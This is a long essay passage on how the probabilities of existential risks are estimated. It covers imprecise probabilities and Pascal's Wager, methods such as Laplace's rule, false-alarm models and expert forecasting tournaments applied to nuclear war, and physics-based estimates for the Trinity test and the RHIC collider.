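In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases where people can work out the chances by calculation or from statistics, and called the rest "uncertainty". A champagne maker who knows what share of the bottles will burst can treat the breakages as a regular cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a much bigger factory doesn't have a large number of similar decisions from which to estimate the chances.

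Munthe treats an existential risk as uncertain, a "knowledge gap" whose size depends on what the decision-maker needs to know. A well-supported range for the number of deaths leaves a gap if the decision rule requires an exact number, but not if the rule works with ranges.

A probability estimate can also be a range. Hájek and Jackson ask how likely it is that your neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry. Hardly anyone would answer 0.6432, and many people couldn't say whether the probability is above a half, but they could probably rule out one in a million. An imprecise probability, such as 0.2 to 0.8, describes this state of mind better than a single number.

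A range of probabilities can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a flood barrier costs £2 million and would prevent £100 million of damage if a flood came. By expected value, it is worth building if the probability of a flood is above 2%. If the estimate is 3% to 40%, the barrier is worth building, even though the range is very wide. An estimate of 1.5% to 2.5% is much narrower, but it doesn't show whether to build the barrier, because the range includes probabilities both above and below 2%.

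The economist John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability*, also published in 1921, distinguished a probability from the weight of the evidence behind it. He compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with an urn holding an unknown mixture. He thought the probability of drawing a white ball was ½ in both cases, but that the evidence had more weight in the first. If someone drew a thousand balls from the second urn, putting each one back, and 500 were white, the probability would still be about ½, but the evidence would have much more weight.

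The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does something similar when it reports a probability and a level of confidence separately. In 2013 it wrote that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with "medium confidence". "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100%, while the confidence level reflects how much evidence there is and how far the experts agree. Rowe and Beard want people who estimate existential risks to do the same. An assessor could then report much more confidence in an estimate of the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike than in one for a catastrophe from AI.

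More evidence doesn't always narrow a range. Rowe and Beard point out that after a century of research, climate scientists still cannot exclude the possibility that the climate's sensitivity to carbon is above 6 degrees. The IPCC calls this "very unlikely", which means a probability of 0 to 10%. Rowe and Beard think a high upper end is a reason to pay more attention to the risk. Policymakers may instead take such a wide range to mean that nobody knows anything and that they can ignore the risk.

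This is sensible for the climate, where the upper end has stayed high even though scientists have tried hard to bring it down, but it would be a bad general rule. A person who knows nothing about a hypothesis has a range from 0 to 1, which has the highest possible upper end. People who followed the rule would therefore give the most attention to the hypotheses they understand least, such as those about Cargile's gods.

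### Whether ignorance separates extinction from God

Debunking Denialism contrasts Häggström's remark that an unknown probability may not be low with Pascal's admission that reason can decide nothing about God. Häggström's remark is true. It is a common mistake to argue that the chance of an AI catastrophe must be negligible because nobody knows what it is, and the bent coin example shows why this doesn't follow. But the remark applies equally to God's existence, so it can't be what distinguishes the existential risk argument from Pascal's Wager.

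Pleading ignorance also weakens the advocate's case more than Karlsson notices. Hájek and Jackson consider two ways to represent the idea that reason can decide nothing. One is to give God's existence an imprecise probability, perhaps covering everything from 0 to 1. Hájek has argued that the Wager fails if the range may include zero, because zero times infinity is zero. The other is to say that God's existence has no probability at all. The calculation then can't be done, because there is nothing to multiply by the infinite reward.

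An advocate who has no idea what p is faces the same trouble with p × r × V. They can't justify spending by its expected value, and would need a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. Their position may even be worse than Pascal's. Susanna Rinard has replied to Hájek that, if God's existence is a contingent matter, a rational person's range of probabilities should not include zero. The infinite prize then gives wagering infinite expected value at every probability in the range. But the value of humanity's future is finite, so raising the bottom of the range from zero to one in a trillion trillion wouldn't help the advocate much.

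But people who call a probability unknown rarely mean that they have no idea what it is. Someone who can't say whether the chance of nuclear war this century is closer to 2% or 30% still knows that thousands of warheads exist, that governments have plans for using them and that wars between states happen. They can reason about the probability from these facts, even if they can't settle on a number. So an advocate can answer Karlsson with a range, as long as there are reasons for both ends.

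### How researchers arrive at their numbers

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They found no single best method, and found that researchers on existential risk often cite badly made estimates when more robust ones exist. The basic difficulty, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, is that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so nobody can calculate their probability directly from past events.

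In the 2018 working paper that preceded the survey, Rowe and Beard graded the main methods as follows.

| Method | How it works | Rigour | Ability to handle uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Count past events and project the rate forward | High | Low |
| Modelling | Break a catastrophe into steps or causes and combine their probabilities | High | Medium |
| Individual opinion | Ask one expert for a best guess | Low | High |
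| Simple survey | Take the average or the middle value of many guesses | Medium | Low |
| Classical approach | Test experts on calibration questions and give the accurate ones more weight | High | High |
| Delphi method | Let experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise | High | High |
| Prediction market | Let people trade on the outcome and treat the price as a probability | Medium | Medium |
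| Superforecasting | Find, train and group people with excellent forecasting records | Medium | Medium |

The grades apply to the methods in general, so a method with a high grade can still give a poor estimate of the chance of extinction. Extrapolation works best when there are many past cases and conditions have stayed the same. There were about ten influenza pandemics in 250 years, which gives a 4% chance of one in any year, but the epidemiologists who used this figure called the evidence anecdotal. Six earthquakes struck Parkfield, California, between 1857 and 1966, roughly 22 years apart. Seismologists predicted the next one for 1988, but it came in 2004.

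The frequency of rare events is especially hard to estimate from past records. If a catastrophe has a 0.4% chance of happening each year, the chance of seeing none in a century is 0.996¹⁰⁰, or about 67%. Researchers with a hundred years of records would therefore probably find nothing and might conclude that the risk was close to zero. For events that would have killed everyone, the record is also biased, because nobody would be left to study it if one had happened.

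Modellers try to get round this by estimating steps that have happened before. For example, they can estimate how often laboratory workers infect themselves and how often such an infection would spread around the world, then multiply the two. But the answer depends on the numbers used, so people can agree on a model and still reach very different estimates. Beard and colleagues describe two teams that applied the same simple model to the risk of a pandemic from influenza research and reached estimates that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

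Expert judgement about extinction risk is hard to check against a track record. Rowe and Beard say that giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions clearly beats taking a plain average. But nobody has a record of predicting extinctions, and superforecasters have typically shown their skill on questions that resolve within about twelve months. Rowe and Beard know of no clear way to tell whether accuracy over months carries over to decades, and they aren't sure that the two are correlated. Prediction markets have the further drawback that nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out.

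A large group of experts is more reliable than its individual members if each is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently. But experts who go to the same conferences and read the same books may share a mistake, and averaging their answers will then preserve it.

Some widely quoted numbers are assumptions made for a particular purpose, not predictions. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed a one in ten thousand chance that a global pandemic started by laboratory research would pose an existential risk. They wanted a realistic lower bound for an argument that biosafety deserved more work. The economist Nicholas Stern produced one of the most cited figures for long-term human extinction because he needed the highest discount rate he thought he could justify. Rowe and Beard warn against quoting such figures out of context. A reader who sees one in a list of extinction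 estimates will easily mistake it for a finding.

Rowe and Beard propose ranking estimates from least to most arbitrary: observed frequencies, carefully structured and pooled judgements, the view of a single expert, and intuitive guesses. This ranking gives a reason to prefer one estimate of a risk to another, but it doesn't show whether the best estimate available is good enough to act on.

### The standard the reply needs

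The reply that technological risks can be estimated succeeds only if the estimates meet two conditions. The evidence must favour the hypothesis over its rivals, and it must confine the probability to a range narrow enough to decide what to do.

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more likely when the first is true than when the second is. On Duncan's view, nothing clearly favours the god who saves believers over the god who saves sceptics. Exact probabilities would not change this, since someone could give each god a credence of precisely 0.001 and still have no reason to worship either. For catastrophes, the most important rival hypothesis is that a precaution will itself cause a disaster.

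How narrow the range has to be depends on the break-even point, as with the flood barrier. For spending against extinction, rearranging p × r × V > c puts the break-even point at

p = c / (r × V).

If V is Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, and a programme would remove 1% of the risk at a cost that could otherwise save a million people, the break-even probability is 10⁶ / (0.01 × 10¹⁶) = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. An estimate of between one in a hundred thousand and one in ten would be too wide to be useful to an insurer, but the whole range is above the break-even probability. An advocate can therefore admit to being very uncertain, provided that evidence, and not mere possibility, keeps the bottom of the range above one in a hundred million. The advocate also needs evidence that the programme would work.

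Munthe would object that any minimum standard of evidence is arbitrary. He thinks people can set one only by deciding how much time and money they should spend on clarifying remote dangers, which is the decision the standard was supposed to help them make. This is a good objection to a fixed cut-off, such as ignoring every probability below one in a million. It is weaker against the break-even test, because the costs and the stakes determine the break-even point. But the objection applies again when the break-even point falls within the estimated range, because more research might then settle the matter, and with stakes this high there always seems to be a case for paying for more.

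## How the probability of nuclear war is estimated, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Nuclear war is the best example for defending the claim that technological risks can be estimated, because there is at least some historical evidence about it. Researchers estimate its probability by counting the years without a nuclear war, modelling how a near miss could have led to one, and asking experts and forecasters.

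### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The simplest way to turn this into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next trial at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

With no wars in 81 years, the rule gives 1/83, or about 1.2% a year. It assumes that, before anyone looked at the record, every yearly chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a different starting assumption, or prior, which gives more weight to chances close to 0 or 1. The formula then becomes (s + ½) / (n + 1), and the answer falls to 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. Both estimates use the same evidence, so the factor of two between them comes entirely from the prior.

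It is tempting to get the chance of a war within a century by compounding 1.2% a hundred times, which gives 1 − (82/83)¹⁰⁰, or about 70%. But this treats 1/83 as the known yearly chance, when it is only an average over many chances that might be the true one. Each further year of peace would also be evidence for the lower ones. After one more quiet year the rule gives 1/84, after two 1/85, and so on. The chance of a hundred quiet years is therefore

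82/83 × 83/84 × … × 181/182 = 82/182 ≈ 45%,

so the chance of war is about 55%. With Jeffreys' prior it is about 33%.

The 81 years without a nuclear war are better evidence against high probabilities. If the yearly chance had been 3.6%, the world would have had only a 5% chance of avoiding a war for that long, which makes 3.6% the 95% upper bound. The same reasoning counts against some past estimates by serious people. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year, as Scouras (2019) reports in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*. At that rate, the chance of the next 19 years passing without one would have been about 1.4%.

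The 81 years without nuclear war can't show whether the yearly probability is very low or zero, since a chance of one in a million would almost certainly have produced the same record. The 1.2% estimate is above zero because of the prior, not because of anything people know about nuclear weapons. A believer could apply the same rule to the Last Judgement. After 2,000 years without it, the rule gives a probability of 1/2,002, or about 0.05%, for the next year and nearly 5% for the next century.

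This is a difficulty for the reply that technological risks can be estimated. Advocates of spending to prevent extinction have to show that the probability is above the break-even point, so the lower end of the range matters most. The years without nuclear war don't help to set that lower end, and the rule that seems to set it works just as well for religious hypotheses. Advocates therefore need evidence about how a nuclear war could start.

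### Crises and false alarms

In 2008 Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, estimated how often confrontations like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 occur and how likely they are to end with somebody using a nuclear weapon. Scouras gives the resulting probability as between 1 and 2 in 1,000 per year, although a list of estimates in the same article gives it as 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Hellman thought the yearly chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia from all causes was on the order of 1%.

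The difficult part of such a calculation is estimating the chance that a crisis turns into a war. President Kennedy told an adviser that during the Cuban missile crisis he had put the chance of the Soviets going to war between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said 26 years later that it was at most 1 in 100. If a crisis of that kind occurs once in 50 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly risk of 0.7% to 1%, and Bundy's imply at most 0.02%. Scouras thinks a historian could argue for either figure today, even with the information that has come out since.

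Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied one route to war in more detail. In their scenario, the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what its leaders believe is a counter-attack. Under the American procedure, officers hold a Missile Display Conference when one sensor system picks up signs of a launch. If a second system confirms the signs, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference with the president, who decides whether to launch. The president has at most about half an hour to decide, and effectively no time if the missile was fired from a submarine close to the coast.

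The yearly rate of accidental war is then the sum, over the different kinds of false alarm, of

rate of the alarm × chance that it reaches the leaders × chance that they launch.

Each year between 1977 and 1983, the United States held 43 to 255 display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. Barrett and colleagues know of no American false alarm that reached the last stage. In the one comparable case, in 1995, Russia's early warning system picked up a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a possible submarine-launched missile, and Russian leaders considered a response but decided against it.

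Barrett and colleagues were unsure of most of the inputs, so they gave each a range and had a computer draw 10,000 combinations. They ran the model twice, since nobody knows whether leaders would believe an alarm when relations were calm.

| Assumption | Mean per year | Median per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods as well as in a crisis | 2% | 0.9% | 0.02% to 7% |
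| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 1% | 0.3% | 0.001% to 5% |

The false alarm counts are real data, and nobody has such data for Cargile's gods. But the last factor in the calculation, the chance that leaders launch, has almost no data behind it. For steps that have never failed, Barrett and colleagues start from a uniform prior, as Laplace's rule does. If the record consists of a single leader who decided not to launch, this method gives an average chance of 1 in 3 that the next one will. They admit that this part of the model shows the method's shortcomings most clearly. Halving the assumed number of past false alarms also doesn't halve the estimated risk, because it leaves fewer occasions on which officers stopped an alarm from going further, which lowers the estimated chance of stopping the next one.

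Barrett and colleagues point out that their median of 0.9% is close to Hellman's 1%, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they took the frequency of crises partly from Hellman. His figure also covers every cause of war between the two countries, whereas theirs covers only false alarms, so both can be right only if false alarms account for nearly all the danger.

They also checked that their mean was below the upper bound for an event that hasn't happened. That bound is 8% a year, based on the 37 years from 1975, when they assume the present procedures began. Any mean below 8% passes, so the check could not have detected an estimate that was a hundred times too low or twice as high as it should be.

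### Asking experts and forecasters

In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists in proliferation and national security to estimate the probability of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. The median answer was 20%, but answers ranged from 0 to 100%. According to Scouras, the most common answers were in the 1–9% range, which only 18 people chose, and there was a strange second cluster at 50–59%.

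Scouras concludes that most of the experts must have been wrong, because the true probability lies in only one band. This assumes that there is a single true probability, whereas people with different evidence can reasonably assign different probabilities. But different evidence can hardly explain why some specialists thought an attack was impossible and others thought it was certain. The cluster just above 50% also suggests that some of them, like Tabarrok's readers, used "fifty-fifty" to mean that they didn't know. Scouras notices the same habit in estimates by individual statesmen and scholars, which tend to be either 1% or 50%.

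Later surveys were more careful. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who had done very well in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts in various fields. They worked in teams, exchanged forecasts and arguments, tried to persuade each other and then gave final answers. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

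The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that, by 2100, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the median nuclear expert gave 8%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* However, there were only 13 nuclear experts, and only four answered the question about nuclear use by 2030.

In their written arguments, most forecasters started from a base rate of zero, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were too small to count as catastrophes under the tournament's definition. Others counted hostile uses of nuclear weapons and got one or two in 77 years, depending on whether they treated the two bombings as separate events. Some left out 1945 because a world war was going on. One team remarked that such choices could change the answer by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters who gave high estimates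 tended to give more weight to the near misses of the Cold War, but a near miss can also be a case of the safeguards working. Forecasters also disagreed about whether 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, was unusually dangerous or just seemed so because it was recent.

In the largest survey of nuclear specialists so far, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people in a war or other incident by 2045. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports a median estimate of 5% for the experts and 1% for the superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10%. The typical expert or superforecaster spent nine hours on two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words to explain the answers. But few of the experts came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, and the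 five conflicts the survey covered involve all three regions.

The respondents also said how certain events would change their forecasts. The median expert saw a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe and fighting between Russia and NATO would triple it. North Korean nuclear tests and summits between rivals made no difference to the median forecast. These answers show that the forecasters were reasoning from evidence about the world, but they don't show that the percentages are accurate.

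### How far apart the estimates are

The estimates cover different periods and different kinds of war, so converting them to yearly rates makes them easier to compare. The table also includes a 1997 survey of 11 nuclear experts, which Williams and colleagues describe, and the forecast for 2022 in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a report on nuclear risk after the invasion.

| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
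|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack anywhere, including by terrorists | 2.2% |
| Laplace's rule | Nuclear war | 1.2% |
| Hellman | Nuclear war between the US and Russia | about 1% |
| Barrett and colleagues (median) | The same, after a false alarm | 0.9% |
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat | 0.7% |
| Jeffreys' prior | Nuclear war | 0.6% |
| Forecasters, 2022 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% |
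| Experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.25% |
| Tournament experts, to 2100 | More than 10% of humanity killed | 0.11% |
| Tournament superforecasters, to 2100 | More than 10% of humanity killed | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | about 0.05% |

The highest figure is about 44 times the lowest. Some of this difference is expected, because an attack with a single bomb is more likely than a war that kills 800 million people. But these are only central estimates. The two intervals that Barrett and colleagues give together run from 0.001% to 7%, a difference of about 7,000 times for a single route to war.

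The superforecasters' figures are also slightly inconsistent. The tournament forecasts for the years up to 2050 come to 0.063% a year for a war that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters of 2024 gave a lower rate, about 0.05%, for a war that kills at least 10 million people. Any war that kills a tenth of humanity also kills 10 million people, so the second rate should be at least as high as the first. The two groups answered at different times and the gap is small, but it suggests that a difference between 0.05% and 0.06% means little.

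The amount of disagreement between people is one measure of a forecast's uncertainty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study designed to measure disagreement among skilled forecasters and subject experts. But if the forecasters all rely on the same few historical cases, they could agree closely and still be wrong.

Scouras, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), finds all the individual estimates he lists to be "of questionable validity". They differ widely and come from either intuition or simple, perhaps simplistic, analysis. The US National Academies reached a similar view in *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Hellman had asked leading scientific bodies to estimate how often nuclear deterrence could be expected to fail, and according to APL, his proposal eventually led Congress to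 order the study. The committee declined to give a number. It found little direct evidence on which to base an empirical estimate, and wrote that an overall figure "may have little or no policy relevance".

### Why the estimates could be badly wrong

Most models multiply probabilities as if the steps were independent. Suppose two warning systems each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm on a particular day. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that both give one that day is 1 in a million. If the same event can trigger both, the chance could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Barrett and colleagues allow for some connections, since leaders are more likely to believe an alarm during a crisis, but they treat most of their inputs as uncorrelated. They assume, for example, that terrorists would not time an attack to coincide with a crisis. The National Academies warn that routes to war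 overlap, and that an accident can combine with false information.

The world has also changed since the data were collected. The false alarm counts are more than 40 years old, and the crisis rate is based mostly on the Cold War. Barrett and colleagues thought in 2013 that this probably made their crisis rate too high, but they added that relations could get worse, and Russia annexed Crimea the following year. The National Academies point to cyber attacks, weapons in space and missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. If the United States attacked such missiles in China to protect its ships, China could think this was the start of an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces. The committee thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that a nuclear war will begin for reasons that analysts have overlooked.

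The probability of an earthquake is easier to estimate than that of nuclear war because forecasting an earthquake doesn't affect whether it happens. Governments respond to estimates of nuclear risk. If they think war is likely, they may take precautions that make it less likely, or they may build weapons that frighten their rivals. An estimate can therefore be reasonable at first and wrong a few years later because people acted on it.

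Some of the most relevant records are secret. The US command responsible for early warning stopped publishing its false alarm rates in the mid-1980s, and some near misses may still be classified. When Kennedy and Bundy gave their odds for the Cuban crisis, neither knew that a Soviet submarine had come close to firing a nuclear torpedo. Because new disclosures about the Cold War can reveal more near misses like this one, they are more likely to raise estimates of the danger than to lower them.

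The record of quiet years also suffers from what Rowe and Beard call the anthropic shadow, the bias that arises because nobody would be left to study a war that killed everyone. Let w be the chance that a nuclear war would have occurred at some point in the 81 years, and q the chance that such a war would have left no survivors. Given that somebody is alive to look at the record, the chance that it contains no war is

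(1 − w) / (1 − w × q).

Suppose the yearly chance of war was 3%, so that w is about 0.915. If every nuclear war leaves survivors, q is 0 and the chance of a quiet record was only 8.5%, which makes 3% look too high. If every nuclear war kills everyone, q is 1 and the formula gives 100%. Survivors would then see a quiet record however dangerous the period had been, so the record could not tell them anything about the danger. One objection to this correction is that safe worlds are more likely than dangerous ones to have anybody in them, so being alive may itself be evidence of safety.

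Whoever is right about that, the correction matters much less if nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction. With q at 5%, it raises the chance of a record without nuclear war only from 8.5% to 8.9%. People who think nuclear war would probably not kill everyone can still use the 81 years as evidence, while those who think it would have to treat them as much weaker evidence or reject the correction.

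### What the estimates are good enough for

A poor estimate of the total risk can still help people choose between precautions. The National Academies think comparisons of risk may be more useful to decision-makers than absolute figures. Errors that affect both sides of a comparison can cancel out. In the model of Barrett and colleagues, moving missile submarines far from the other country's coast gives leaders more time to recognise a false alarm. If both countries did this convincingly, the model's median estimate of the risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Taking both countries' forces off alert half the time would reduce it from 0.9% to about 0.5%. If the model overstates how often false alarms occur, the 0.9% is too high, but giving leaders more time would still reduce the risk.

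Williams and colleagues asked directly about r, the fraction of the risk that a programme would remove. The median expert thought that a secure crisis communications network for the leaders of nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster said 15%. For a bundle of six policies including the network, the figures were 50% and 42%.

Scouras is much less confident about larger measures. He argues that often nobody knows whether a proposal would make things better or worse. Cutting the number of weapons would make the worst possible war less destructive, but if fear of that war keeps the peace, the cuts might also make war more likely. Barrett and colleagues mention that even moving submarines has a possible drawback, because a country that expects its rival's submarines to stay far away is easier to surprise with a short-range attack.

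Where the sign of r is reasonably clear, the estimates can support spending without any reference to future generations. The median expert thought that $500 million spent on getting the communications network adopted would raise its chance of adoption from 15% to 25%. Multiplying the medians gives

0.10 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 10 million = 12,500 expected lives,

or $40,000 for each life, even if the war killed no more than 10 million people. With the superforecasters' medians the result is 1,200 lives at about $420,000 each. This is crude, because the medians come from separate questions, and a more sceptical reader can cut the result by another factor of ten. But US regulators routinely accept safety rules that cost several million dollars for each life saved. Nothing here resembles Pascal's Wager. The probability is a few per cent, the stakes are an ordinary disaster multiplied many times, and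 the money would be reasonably well spent on figures that are only roughly right.

### From nuclear war to extinction

The existential risk argument needs a different probability, the chance of extinction from nuclear war. This is

P(war) × P(extinction, given war),

and everything so far has concerned the first factor. When defenders of the estimability reply use nuclear war as their example, they tend to leave out the second.

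Scouras thinks the second factor is zero, or close enough to ignore. He agrees that a nuclear war could kill billions of people and set civilisation back by centuries, but he sees "no credible scenario" in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth. People first feared that a nuclear bomb might cause extinction by igniting the atmosphere. After the Second World War they feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, as in Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957). When scientists understood fallout better, people feared damage to the ozone layer instead, and then, in the 1980s, nuclear winter. Scouras suspects that some campaigners have exaggerated the danger to strengthen the case for disarmament.

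The earlier fears proved wrong, which is a reason to be cautious about the latest one, nuclear winter, but doesn't refute it. Smoke from burning cities would absorb sunlight, warm the air around it and rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. It could then block sunlight for years and ruin harvests even in countries that weren't bombed. Barrett and colleagues write that a large war between the United States and Russia could lead to the collapse of civilisation and even to human extinction. Scouras replies that few scientists seem to regard nuclear winter as an extinction threat, and that disputes over the physics and over the researchers' possible bias against nuclear weapons have kept the predictions from gaining acceptance.

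The National Academies took the theory of nuclear winter more seriously than Scouras did. Their 2023 report says that newer climate models support the early findings, and that smoke from large wildfires has now been seen to lift itself into the stratosphere. If tens to hundreds of cities burned, hundreds of millions of people could be at risk of starvation. That would be one of the worst disasters in history, but far short of extinction. So scientists who defend the theory could still agree with Scouras about whether anyone would survive.

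In 2021 Congress asked for a separate study of the climate question, which was published as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Researchers were still divided when it came out, according to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025). The study follows the chain of causes from the explosions to the effects on society. The uncertainty is greatest near the beginning, where it depends on how cities burn and how much smoke they produce, and near the end, where it depends on ecosystems and on what people do. It also accumulates from step to step. If four steps are each uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, their product can be wrong by as much as a factor of 16. The committee's main message, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, was that researchers should pay less attention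 to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes. This is sensible advice for most purposes, but estimating the risk of extinction requires attention to the extreme cases.

The tournament of 2022 has the best available forecasts of it. The question counted any fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity | 4% | 8% |
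| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Second row divided by the first | about 2% | about 7% |

The last row roughly approximates the chance of extinction given a catastrophe. Nobody in the tournament forecast that chance directly, and dividing one median by another doesn't give the median forecaster's view. The chance of extinction given any nuclear war would be lower, since many possible nuclear wars would kill less than a tenth of humanity.

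The experts' estimate of the probability of nuclear catastrophe is twice the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction is more than seven times as high. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict. Some forecasters thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Several pointed out that most targets would be in the Northern Hemisphere and that people live on remote Pacific islands and in the Arctic.

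The tournament's question also left out a permanent collapse with millions of survivors, which Bostrom's definition includes. Nobody can estimate the chance of recovery from past cases, because there is no record of industrial civilisations collapsing.

In the earlier example, spending to prevent extinction was worth it if the risk was above one in a hundred million. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.074% is 74,000 times that, so it could be far too high and still pass the test. The argument therefore depends heavily on the evidence that the risk is not effectively zero. For the chance of war, that evidence includes thousands of warheads, recorded false alarms and leaders who thought they were close to launching. For extinction after a war, it consists of climate models that nobody has tested against a real nuclear war, and guesses about whether a few thousand people somewhere could feed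 themselves. On Rowe and Beard's ranking, the forecasts of extinction are pooled judgements at best, and much closer to intuition than the forecasts of war.

These estimates are still less arbitrary than a credence in one of Cargile's gods, because the people who disagree about them know which questions divide them. Researchers can measure how much soot burning materials produce and how high it rises. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* argues that the long-term effects would depend crucially on how food production adapted, and proposes field trials that imitate the conditions of a nuclear winter. Scouras's view would become more plausible if hardy crops grew well in such trials, while the experts' estimate of 0.55% would be harder to dismiss if everything died.

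## Experiments with no precedent: estimates from physical theory

Forecasters estimating the chance of a nuclear war can count past crises and false alarms, but physicists planning a new kind of experiment may have no comparable record. If the experiment could destroy the Earth, they can't run trials first, so they have to estimate the danger from theory. They did this for the first nuclear test, for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, and for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

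### Setting fire to the air

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that a fission bomb could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, worked on the problem and found this "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalls in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Robert Oppenheimer discussed the danger with Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot air cools, and they decided that only experiments could confirm that the bomb would not set off this reaction.

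Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a classified report. Fusion adds energy to hot air, while the electrons in it radiate energy away as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The fire can spread only if

energy gained from fusion > energy lost as radiation.

Where they had no data, the three deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nuclei fuse about as often as their size allows. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, but according to the report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only bombs far larger than those then planned could produce such temperatures.

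The report gives no probability. It ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had no satisfactory experimental basis. The three wrote the report the year after the Trinity test of July 1945, so the test could not have gone ahead in spite of its call for further work, as Häggström (2025) describes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. But he is right that the people in charge made the decision without being sure.

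A number appeared later, in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculation had come out slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent was puzzled, because nothing in the report yields such a figure. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, says he asked Bethe, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

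In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction with an accelerator built for the purpose, and found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. The theoretical answer was right, but the only probability anyone attached to it seems to have been made up.

### Cosmic rays and strange matter

In 1999, as Brookhaven prepared to smash gold nuclei together, the physicist Frank Wilczek published a comment calling a disaster involving strange matter "not plausible". His denial helped spread the worry, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), and he ended up on the committee that Brookhaven asked to look into it. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible disasters.

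One scenario was that the collider would create a black hole. This happens when a mass M is squeezed into a region of size R so small that 2GM/(Rc²) reaches 1, where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Even on very generous assumptions, RHIC would reach only 10⁻²². This estimate comes from theory alone, and it is so far below 1 that refining it would be pointless.

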